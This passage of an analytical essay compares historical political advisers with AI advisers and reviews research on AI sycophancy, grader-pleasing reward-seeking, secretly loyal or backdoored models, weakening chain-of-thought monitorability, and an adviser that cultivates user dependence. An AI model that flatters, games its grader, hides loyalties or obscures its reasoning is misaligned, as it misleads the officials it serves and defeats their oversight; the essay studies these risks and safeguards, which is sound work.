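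The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. They turned down all three AI advisers in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them in the same situations. They turned down all three in 27% of cases when the AI would draft a message for them to review, although those cases involved different tasks.

These participants were much warier of letting an AI act than of asking its opinion. If officials feel the same way, they will guard their right to decide but leave their sources of information relatively unguarded. Most of the advisers in this history got their power from controlling that information. The experiment is only weak evidence about officials, because the tasks were hypothetical and nobody had to live with the results.

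### What nobody has recorded

No public record shows a leader's decision changing because of AI advice. Kristersson and Wildberger have described how they habitually use AI, and Kyle's prompts show what he asked but not what resulted. The intelligence agencies have announced products without saying what anyone did after reading them.

A convincing record of AI's influence on a decision would need to include what the leader intended beforehand, the prompt, the answer and the final decision. Even that might miss an AI summary that an official included in an early draft of a briefing. Researchers could also compare many decisions, as Jost and colleagues did with hawkish and dovish advisers, if departments adopted AI tools at different times and kept good records of who used them.

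The older paper systems left a better record of advice. Historians can still follow an argument through Nixon's White House by reading the staff secretary's cover memos. They could do the same with a chatbot's advice only if offices kept the prompts and answers, and Wildberger's ministry has said that he officially has no prompts or answers.

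## Where do human precedents fail to predict the power of an AI adviser?

An office that saved its prompts to an AI adviser could repeat a consultation, which nobody can do with Cheney's lunch. It can give the same papers to a different model, or change one detail and give them to the same model, and see whether the advice changes. No earlier principal could make this comparison, though it covers only half of the counterfactual test for power because the principal can't decide afresh each time.

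Some differences between human and AI advisers lower the AI's power in this way, and others raise it.

### Asking again with different facts

A human adviser who is asked the same question six times will realise he is being tested and remember his first answer. An AI model doesn't remember earlier sessions unless the product stores them, so a minister's staff can repeat a question in new sessions, changing only the minister's party, her known opinion or the figure on which the recommendation is supposed to depend. If the advice changes when only her party does, or stays the same when the crucial figure is reversed, something other than the facts is determining it. Being able to test advice this way lowers the adviser's power, provided that someone runs the tests.

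The best test of advice would be to change the truth and see whether the advice changes with it. An office can't do that when the question is whether a neighbouring country will attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off that person seems to be. The paper shows that a tester can still work out how closely the advice follows the truth by separately varying what the user says she wants and what she says she believes. A ministry could invent one official who wants strict regulation and expects it to fail, another who dislikes regulation and expects it to work, and two more whose hopes and expectations agree. That would separate the effects of hopes and expectations, which AlgorithmWatch's emails did not do.

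Arguing with an AI adviser is much less informative than arguing with a human one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. The base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A president can learn something by asking a good analyst "Are you sure?" and seeing whether he stands his ground, but she would learn very little by asking most of these models. The tests used openly available models, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently.

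Questioning a model also can't reveal an option it has never been exposed to, just as debate among Eisenhower's advisers couldn't supply facts that none of them had.

### No faction of its own

A government can remove an AI adviser without making an enemy. An AI has no wealth or standing, no allies in Congress and no career to return to. Human favourites often lost their power when their patron died, whereas a government can end an AI's role by cancelling a contract. British officials lost the AI tool Redbox in 2025 and moved to other tools within months. An office can also have two models summarise the same papers and compare the results, while it would make little sense for a president to employ two chiefs of staff to do the same reading every morning.

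The company that supplies the model does have wealth and standing. The American government's 2026 dispute was with Anthropic, the supplier, rather than with its software. Some of the bargaining power a human adviser would have held had passed to a firm that most of the model's users never deal with. A model is also easy to replace only while someone in the office still knows how to do the work. If the officials who used to summarise consultation responses have left, the minister can change suppliers but can't easily do without one.

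An AI adviser has less power of its own because it has no faction, but this helps a principal less if one company supplies everything or if her staff have forgotten how to manage without the AI.

### The same adviser in every office

Roosevelt's aides were careful with facts because the president might have heard about the matter from someone else, who had different sources and often different interests. But the same AI model can simultaneously advise a leader, her rivals and the officials who check her department's work.

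Suppose three groups could notice a serious flaw in a plan: the staff who draft it, the Treasury officials who review it and the opposition's researchers. If each group misses one flaw in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they all rely on the same model and miss whatever it misses, all three will miss one in ten. In practice the result would fall somewhere between these figures, since the groups ask different questions. AlgorithmWatch's test suggests that one model might give each side arguments for its own position, but it would draw them all from the same material, with the same gaps.

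The gaps in an AI adviser's information may depend on decisions made without politics in mind. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, which describes an experiment on Japanese politics by its author and Sho Miyazaki, reports that news organisations which scrutinise political claims increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, to protect their businesses. Some campaign websites stay open to these programs, so a model may take in a politician's claims without the journalism that questions them. A publisher that blocks the programs therefore acts as a distant gatekeeper for every minister who uses the model.

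After the Gulf of Tonkin affair, the Senate investigators who checked an agency's account relied on material from that same agency. The problem was limited to one agency and one incident, but a popular model could create it across many subjects and several governments at once. This difference in scale is perhaps the clearest way the precedents understate an AI adviser's power.

### More advice than anyone can check

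Jerry Jones gave a proposal's "natural enemies" a day or two to read a few pages. An AI can write a forty-page plan with annexes in minutes, and revise it as soon as someone objects. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this makes the principal less likely to inform herself and the adviser more likely to be informed. If her chance fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and the adviser's rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the adviser would have real authority in about 90% of cases, up from 72%.

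An official could check a sample of the briefings, but rare problems are easy to miss. If one briefing in 50 is badly slanted, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no slanted ones. Even if the sample contains one, the official may not recognise the slant.

AI can also help check advice, and a principal with a fast, reliable research tool may be better informed than any minister before her. Developers already use AI to check AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one leading AI system to review another's actions and reasoning. The volume of advice therefore raises the first AI's power unless the second has different weaknesses. If both share a blind spot, the second AI's review gives the principal more to read without protecting her any better.

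### Someone behind the adviser

While Yeoman Radford worked for the National Security Council's liaison office, he copied Kissinger's papers for the Joint Chiefs. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which AI systems have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, which builds on their work, defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests while concealing that it does so. The actor might be a company's chief executive, an engineer with access to the training process or a foreign government that has broken in.

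Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on a small group seizing power, and AI systems that can act would help such a group far more than one that only gives advice. A disloyal AI adviser would have to influence decisions by selecting facts and framing options. It could be accurate about pensions, hospitals and roads, but slightly understate the case for regulating its developer. Its good record on everything else would make the principal less likely to check its advice on regulation.

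Some evidence suggests that developers could build a model with hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But inserting a flaw in response to a date is much simpler than serving someone's political interests across thousands of conversations. The warning about secret loyalties is based on what people could do, and there is no known case in any government.

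If such a loyalty existed, every copy would share it, which would give the person behind the model far more power than any human spy. That would also make the loyalty more vulnerable to exposure, because an investigator who found it in one copy would have found it in all of them, whereas Radford's exposure revealed one leak in one office. Anyone else with access to the same model could also look for the loyalty.

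The AI that Egorov and Sonin describe tilts towards what each user would like to believe, so it would lean left for one minister and right for another. No one is secretly directing this tilt. A developer's hidden agenda would more likely push both ministers the same way. Testers could use this difference to distinguish the two problems, although a clever developer might disguise an agenda as ordinary flattery.

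### Pleasing the user

An AI that favours its user's views resembles the intelligence analysts who changed their judgements to suit a president. Like them, it may mislead the user without having much power over her.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a user who underestimates how much the AI tilts its answers to suit her politics mistakes that accommodation for information and ends up with more extreme beliefs. A user who expects the tilt corrects for it, but she still learns less than she would from a neutral adviser because the AI's messages depend less on the truth. Crawford and Sobel's minister had the same problem, since she wasn't fooled by her agency but still couldn't get a precise figure from it.

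In their model, users who already know more receive more informative and less tilted advice, so Weber's amateur, who most needs an expert, gets the worst advice. The distortion also matters most when a person's wishes and expectations differ. Tilted advice would barely change the belief of a minister who both hopes and believes that crime is falling, but it could talk a minister who hopes crime is falling and suspects it isn't out of a sound suspicion. These results come from a model of rational and less rational users, not from measurements of any existing chatbot.

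Researchers have found a tendency to flatter in real AI systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. The company had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later used a training signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to a source cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how questions like the one in its title affect 106 models. A developer can easily create this problem in every office at once, but it can also respond quickly when users notice, whereas no ruler could have changed how all his courtiers behaved in a week.

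Better models won't necessarily be less sycophantic. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which sycophantic AI made users more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships, and could keep them from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

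A leader can encourage human analysts to disagree with her by rewarding those who do. This approach has much less effect on an AI model because its habits come from training, though she can instruct it to argue against her and can hide her own opinion when she asks for advice.

### Pleasing the grader

An AI model's behaviour is also shaped by a grader that its user never meets. In reinforcement learning, developers use this grader, often another program, to score the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, investigated whether such training teaches a model to do what the grader would score highly even when users or developers want something else.

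The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy of each version learned that graders rewarded a certain way of writing code and that another party, such as users, preferred the alternative. The other learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks.

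The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy whose grader supposedly liked the first style used it 70% of the time, and the other copy used it 40%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 30 points. A model that ignored both the grader and the users would show no gap, and one that favoured the users would show a negative gap. Comparing the copies rules out the possibility that the model simply wrote more code in any style it had read about.

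The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the gap between the two stayed small. The researchers also tested honesty with tasks in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish the job. Whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

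To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks, and the gap rose from 33 points to 86. It moved far less in a second such model, which seemed to have absorbed the cheating less deeply. These checks make the measure more convincing. But the versions of o3 came from the middle of training and were not released to the public in that state, and their beliefs about graders came from invented documents. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what this kind of training can do, but weaker evidence of how an AI adviser to a minister would behave. More recently, but much less systematically, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest large model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate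 highly.

The nearest human equivalent to an AI adviser trained to satisfy a grader is a British private secretary, whose career depends more on the civil service than on the minister he serves. But his superiors are people the minister can meet, and they have views about government. A grader may simply reward complete and confident answers, whatever policy they favour. An adviser that wrote for such a grader might regularly give the minister more certainty than the evidence allowed, though it wouldn't steer her towards a particular policy.

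Grader-pleasing also weakens the advantage of repeated questioning. A model that behaves well because it believes a grader is rewarding good behaviour may pass every test that it recognises as a test. Hidden checks would be more informative, and they are at least easier to arrange for software than for a chief of staff. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the paper's method could perhaps detect sycophancy or secret loyalties, but said the team hadn't explored this much.

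### Reading the adviser's reasoning

No president could read Kissinger's thoughts while he summarised a dispute, but many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Where the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, a checker can sometimes find in it an inconvenient fact that the model left out of the answer. Being open to this kind of check lowers the adviser's power in a way that has no human precedent.

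People can monitor an AI adviser by reading the reasoning it writes out, but this may become harder. In March 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might change. That November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, examined two abilities that make the written steps less useful: solving problems without writing any steps, and controlling what the steps reveal. The researchers found that better initial training and some design changes increase the first ability, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this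 way.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A principal with a partly reliable record of her adviser's reasoning is still better off than Nixon was, as long as she remembers its limits. If models learn to control what they write, the record will become more like the minutes of a meeting than a private diary, and a principal who takes it as the adviser's private reasoning may trust the adviser too much.

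### Admitting ignorance

An adviser gains influence when the principal can't tell which of the adviser's claims are guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this problem in AI models. It asks factual questions on many subjects and calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the correct one.

| Model | How often it guesses when it doesn't know |
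|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly, guessed wrongly on about 5 and declined to answer the rest (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Around 93% of the answers it gave were therefore right. A model that knew exactly as much but guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) would give about 25 wrong answers, and only 70% of its answers would be right. A minister who saw only confident answers from each model could not tell which was more reliable.

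It is hard to say whether AI advisers are better or worse than human ones in this respect, because nobody has put the same questions to cabinet secretaries. Judging by these results, AI advisers seem to differ too much for a single prediction to cover them all. The results can also change with an update. Carbon has more factual knowledge than Argon, the earlier Gemini model, but guesses nearly three times as often when it lacks the answer. An official who had learned how far to trust Argon would have to learn again with Carbon, and might not notice that the adviser had changed. Much of what ministers ask also has no known answer, and a test of facts can't measure how a model handles such questions.

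### Reliance that grows with use

The differences so far concern single pieces of advice, but long service may matter more. Margaret Thatcher kept Charles Powell for years, and colleagues came to find it hard to tell his views from hers. Oberman, a mathematician, has modelled how an adviser that can only talk might gain this kind of influence by making a person rely on it. He describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds it usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't work out the route alone, though she never wanted to lose that ability.

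The model has two equations. One describes what happens next in the world, and the other describes how reliance changes:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) × T₀(x(t)) + ε(t) × D(x(t), m(t))

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η(m(t)) × (1 − ε(t))

In the first equation, x is the state of the person's affairs and ε is her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. With probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway, leading to the outcomes T₀, and with probability ε she follows the message m, leading to the outcomes D. The sign ~ means the next state is drawn at random from this mixture.

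In the second equation, δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it. A message can only change the part of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, 1 − ε. If every message closes 1% of that gap and reliance fades by 1% each round, reliance eventually settles at 50%.

Each round, the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible or "cultivate", which means sending a slightly less helpful message that builds dependence. Its reward is the user's approval. Cultivating reduces that approval by c in the current round. But a user who relies on the adviser more is less inclined to second-guess its answers, so every later round brings an extra a × ε of approval (Oberman writes the weight a as α). The adviser values each later round at γ times the one before.

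In his example a = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, reliance starts at zero, and it doesn't fade during a session. Cultivating in the first round therefore costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in each round that follows. In a session of n rounds, the extra approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

For 15 rounds this comes to 0.097, slightly less than the cost, so the best policy is never to cultivate. For 16 rounds it comes to 0.102, so cultivating is worthwhile. The break-even point is about 15.6 rounds.

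The switch is less dramatic than it sounds. Oberman's formulas show how much reliance the best policy builds in sessions of different lengths.

| Length of session | Messages that cultivate | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The sixteenth round creates the incentive, but the damage comes from long relationships. In the example, the person left alone would always choose a difficult task that she values, but the adviser directs her to an easier one. With no limit on the session, she ends up doing the easier task nearly half the time. The adviser gains no new means of acting, and a check at the start would have found no reliance on it.

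A different choice of numbers could move the switch to two rounds or remove it altogether. The model's value is in showing that the same adviser, with the same reward, can behave harmlessly in short conversations and build dependence in long ones. Several assumptions matter:

- People either comply with the advice or ignore it. Nobody uses it to form a plan of her own, as a driver might who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.
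- One number describes all of a person's reliance, although a minister might follow an AI on drafting and ignore it on defence.
- The link between reliance and approval is an assumption, not a finding. Without it, the adviser would have no reason to cultivate.
- The person's wants and her unaided skill stay the same. Oberman notes that skill declines with disuse, which would make her position worse.

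The assumption that users either comply with advice or ignore it leaves out the response that the economists' models describe. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a minister draws her own conclusions from her agency's message, which Oberman's user doesn't do. Real officials fall somewhere between the two, and probably act more like Oberman's user when they are tired or in a hurry.

Two more of the model's assumptions may not hold for an AI adviser, with opposite effects on its predicted power. The first is that the adviser plans ahead, giving up approval today for more approval later. A system trained only on how people rate each separate answer would not make that trade, so in the model it would never cultivate dependence. The second is that building dependence lowers approval at first. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o suggests that flattery may be popular immediately, and in that case an adviser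 could build dependence without planning ahead, and even short sessions would offer no protection.

Oberman connects his measure to older work on power. Dahl asked what a person would otherwise have done, which the model represents as T₀. Agenda control corresponds to the shrinking set of outcomes that the person can still guarantee for herself. The model doesn't cover advisers who change what people want. The sociologist Steven Lukes regarded this as another form of power, and it leaves the people subject to it with nothing to complain about.

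### Which precedents tell us most

Intelligence reports shaped to please a leader are the most informative precedent. They don't require anyone to seek power, researchers have measured the same tendency in AI models, and in both cases the leader mistakes agreement for confirmation. The main difference is that analysts leaned towards Johnson's views because of what he might do to them, whereas a model leans towards a leader's views because of how its developers trained it. A leader who is more tolerant of disagreement therefore won't solve the problem.

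Staff secretaries and British private offices come next, because AI tools already do much of their work, such as summarising papers, sorting messages and suggesting replies. These offices show how much discretion such tasks involve, even for people who try to be fair. But they are a poor guide to the scale of an AI adviser's power, since no staff secretary also worked for the president's opponents.

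The records of National Security Council meetings are the best evidence that changing the advisers changes the decisions, so it is reasonable to expect that changing an AI model could too. I rank them below the staff offices only because the size of the effect can't be carried over to an AI adviser, since the council's advisers were senior officials who argued with each other in front of the president.

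Advisers who had their own agenda, such as Kissinger, are less informative about an AI that is merely sycophantic or badly tuned. They would be much more relevant if a developer gave a model a secret loyalty, or if a model pursued aims that nobody intended.

Wei Zhongxian, Bormann and others who ruled in a leader's name are the least useful precedents for an AI that only informs. They depended on giving orders that others obeyed as the leader's own, and Wei also controlled the secret police. An office that let an AI send instructions under the minister's name would have reason to treat them as some of the most relevant precedents.

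## Which safeguards against advisers carry over to AI?

Human advisers kept one another in check when they had different information and goals and answered to a principal who had time to listen and could replace them. An office can easily consult several AI models and replace any of them. It is harder to find models that draw on different information and to make sure the principal still looks into matters herself.

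### Asking a second model

Roosevelt got second opinions by giving two people the same job. A minister who consults an AI model can get one in a minute by asking another company's model the same question, but this helps only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

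A minister is likely to use the most accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A group of n models is then worth roughly this many independent ones:

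n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. A leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, had an average correlation of only 0.07, so such a pair is equivalent to nearly 1.9. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and an adviser that is often wrong raises many false alarms.

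Agreement between models is some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right 72% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong together. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

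Taking the majority answer from several models can also mean rejecting a correct one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A minister would do better to find out why the models disagree, much as Cicconi phoned the people whose objections were missing from a memo.

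Estimates of how much AI models' errors overlap vary widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.43 or 0.21 for models from six developers, depending on how the researchers scored the answers. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the other models averaged 0.90 with each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied forecasting, which is closer to a minister's work, and found a correlation of 0.77 among three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 would appear even between forecasters with nothing in common, because an event that surprises everyone makes them all wrong in the same direction.

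A ministry therefore can't judge models' independence from the companies' names, but it can test for it on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests another clue, which is how much two models' writing has in common, measured by how well a compression program can shorten their texts together. Across 38 models, the pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

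People also often give up a right answer when all their advisers agree on a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions with advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three advisers than with one. Five advisers gave no further benefit. Participants who started with the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong answer, but 60% of the time when one adviser disagreed with the other two. These advisers were simple prediction programs, but a minister who consults several models that make the same mistakes would often see them agree on a wrong answer too.

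### When the first adviser expects the second

An official who knows that the minister will consult a chatbot can ask it the same question first and adjust his advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models such an adviser. Suppose a minister's first guess for a budget is 40 million, her chatbot would also suggest 40 million, and an official wants her to choose 60 million. She gives equal weight to every figure she has.

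| How often she consults the chatbot | Figure the official gives | Her budget without the chatbot | Her budget with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 60 | – |
| Half the time | 86 | 63 | 55 |
| Always | 100 | – | 60 |

If she always consults the chatbot, the official cancels out its effect completely, but he can't do this if he doesn't know whether she will consult it. Roosevelt's aides were careful for a similar reason. In this example, the official misses his target by the most, on average, when she consults the chatbot 60% of the time.

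That uncertainty protects her only if the official's target is bad. If 60 million is the right budget, the uncertainty makes her decisions worse. The minister in the model also takes a figure of 100 at face value, whereas Crawford and Sobel's minister would suspect exaggeration. An official would find it harder to cancel out a chatbot's advice if he couldn't predict it.

Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people play a city manager who makes forecasts, using advice the researchers had written in advance. When advice from both a workplace AI and a personal AI appeared automatically, players gave 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to the workplace AI and 28% to the personal one. When they had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character one. Some players tried and ran out of time, and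 the longer codes came later in the game, so fatigue may have contributed. Still, 20 of the 69 never obtained the optional advice. Busy decision-makers may likewise skip a second opinion that takes extra effort to get.

### Debate between models

In an AI version of George's multiple advocacy, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. Compared with hearing one side, debate improved the judge's decisions only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as claims to verify. In two pairings of models, debate gave no benefit, and the judges verified far less after hearing a critic. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit,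 and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Rebuttals may matter more when the critic has learned to cheat. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models through debate and weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, but had made no difference to the normal one in preliminary tests.

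A minister may be a better judge of a debate than a weak AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report their main result in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If the minister is the better judge, she should read the debate herself, because a weak model would have to judge the arguments in order to summarise them, and weak models do that badly.

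Debate can't supply a fact or an option that both models lack. A minister can check some of the claims in the argument, such as what another country's law says, but she can't run a program to check the forecast she most needs, which is whether a tax reform will work.

### The principal's own checking

According to the story about Fouquet, Louis XIV examined the accounts himself, with Colbert's help. Most offices rely on the same safeguard when they require a person to approve what an AI recommends.

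People are poor at spotting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment where participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Richer displays didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Participants accepted correct advice more often with one version of the display than with another (77% versus 68%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35% versus 44%).

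Advice can also stop people from checking at all. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that even accurate advice can make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse. Their example, worked out below for 100 patients, is a doctor who must decide whom to treat.

| Condition | Patients | Effect of treating each one |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30 | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60 | −3 |
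| Severe illness | 10 | +3 |

The doctor can't see which condition each patient has, but she can order tests, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove. Without AI, she orders some tests, and her decisions produce a benefit of 36.4. The tests cost her 24.4, leaving a net benefit of 12.

An AI then identifies the ten severe cases without error. The doctor treats them, for a benefit of 30. Among the other 90 patients, treatment would harm two for every one it helped. Testing them thoroughly would cost about 57 and gain at most 30, and cheaper tests aren't worth their cost either, so she tests and treats none of them. Her decisions now produce a total benefit of 30 instead of 36.4, a fall of 17.6%. The doctor is better off because she no longer pays for tests, but the patients with mild illness go untreated. Before the AI, the large benefit of finding severe cases justified tests that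 also found some of the mild ones.

Whether advice can lower the average quality of a decision-maker's choices depends on how that quality varies with what she believes before testing. If the graph of this relationship never bends downwards, no advice can lower the average. This is always the case with only two possibilities, such as attack or no attack, but with three or more, advice can do harm. Where harm is possible, gradually improving the advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better.

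A minister is in a similar position, since checking takes her own time and effort while other people bear most of the consequences. She could avoid the problem by choosing her checks before she sees the advice, then making them whatever the advice is. If the doctor still ran her original tests and also used the AI's answer, her decisions could only improve.

Another approach is to keep human judgements separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures using 10 sets of recorded decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and an AI judge the case independently, and a second person decides if the two disagree. The independent procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average, though it needed the second person in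 22% to 49% of cases.

When the AI was wrong, however, the independent procedure did about 12 points worse. People who had already reached the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure still did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A minister who fears that the AI's advice will occasionally be slanted on her most important decisions should worry more about the 12-point loss than the average gain.

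### Caps and resets

Departments sometimes limit how long one adviser serves. With a similar aim, the Foreign Office tried to move Charles Powell out of Thatcher's office, but failed. Oberman examines two equivalents for an AI whose influence grows with use: a cap on reliance and a regular reset.

A cap on reliance has to come from outside the conversation, because a check at launch doesn't stop reliance from rising later. In the simplest example, a person whose reliance can't exceed 10% can't lose more than 10% of what she could otherwise achieve. The general guarantee is much weaker, since one misdirected choice can affect everything that follows. If she values each round at 95% of the one before, the guarantee is informative only if the cap is below 5%. A cap also does nothing about decisions the adviser has already influenced, and an adviser still below the cap has a reason to make her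 more dependent.

A reset can remove an adviser's incentive to build dependence. In the example from the previous section, the adviser gains nothing by doing so if every session ends after 15 rounds. But a reset doesn't limit how much dependence can grow within a session. If each message could close a fifth of the gap between a minister's current reliance and complete reliance, she could go from none to 96% in those 15 rounds. The reset also has to lower her reliance, and deleting a chatbot's memory doesn't change her habits. If she begins every session already following half of its advice, she is back at half after each reset.

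A cap on reliance restricts good advice along with bad, and a reset discards useful history, such as why the office rejected the same proposal last year. British private offices are valuable partly because they remember such things. Neither remedy restores skills that the minister and her staff have lost through disuse. A ministry could only approximate a cap, perhaps by handling a fixed share of its decisions without AI, because Oberman's results are mathematical and reliance would be hard to measure in a real office.

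### Outside inspectors

A ministry can test a model's answers, but it can't examine how the developer trained the model. Outside inspectors could do so if they had enough access. Official inquiries such as the WMD Commission play a similar role for human advisers, though that commission could judge only the material it saw.

The testing organisations METR and Apollo Research have evaluated AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. With enough access to the training process, such inspectors would be better placed than any minister to find a secret loyalty in a model or a grader that rewards false confidence. But their access depends largely on the companies they inspect, whereas a bank can't turn away the examiners its regulator sends. AI inspectors also can't tell a minister whether her briefing left something out, since that depends on her office's prompts and documents.

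### Rules for officials

The nearest human counterpart to a record of chatbot use is the staff secretary's cover memo. In June 2026 AlgorithmWatch published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, by Helming and Marsh, which includes guidelines for keeping such a record. Under these guidelines, whenever a chatbot might influence the framing, options or conclusions of a piece of work, one named person is responsible for its use and another checks it. The first person tries to challenge the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record of what it contributed, what the office accepted and which other approaches the office considered.

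In one example, an official uses a chatbot to prepare a briefing on city traffic. He first lists the groups affected and their interests without using AI, so that his manager can see later what the chatbot changed. When he asks for the best approach, the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When he asks how to limit costs for commuters on low incomes, it recommends more public transport. Its first answer had treated "best" as "most efficient". He also changes the stated audience and removes the names of sources to see whether the answers change.

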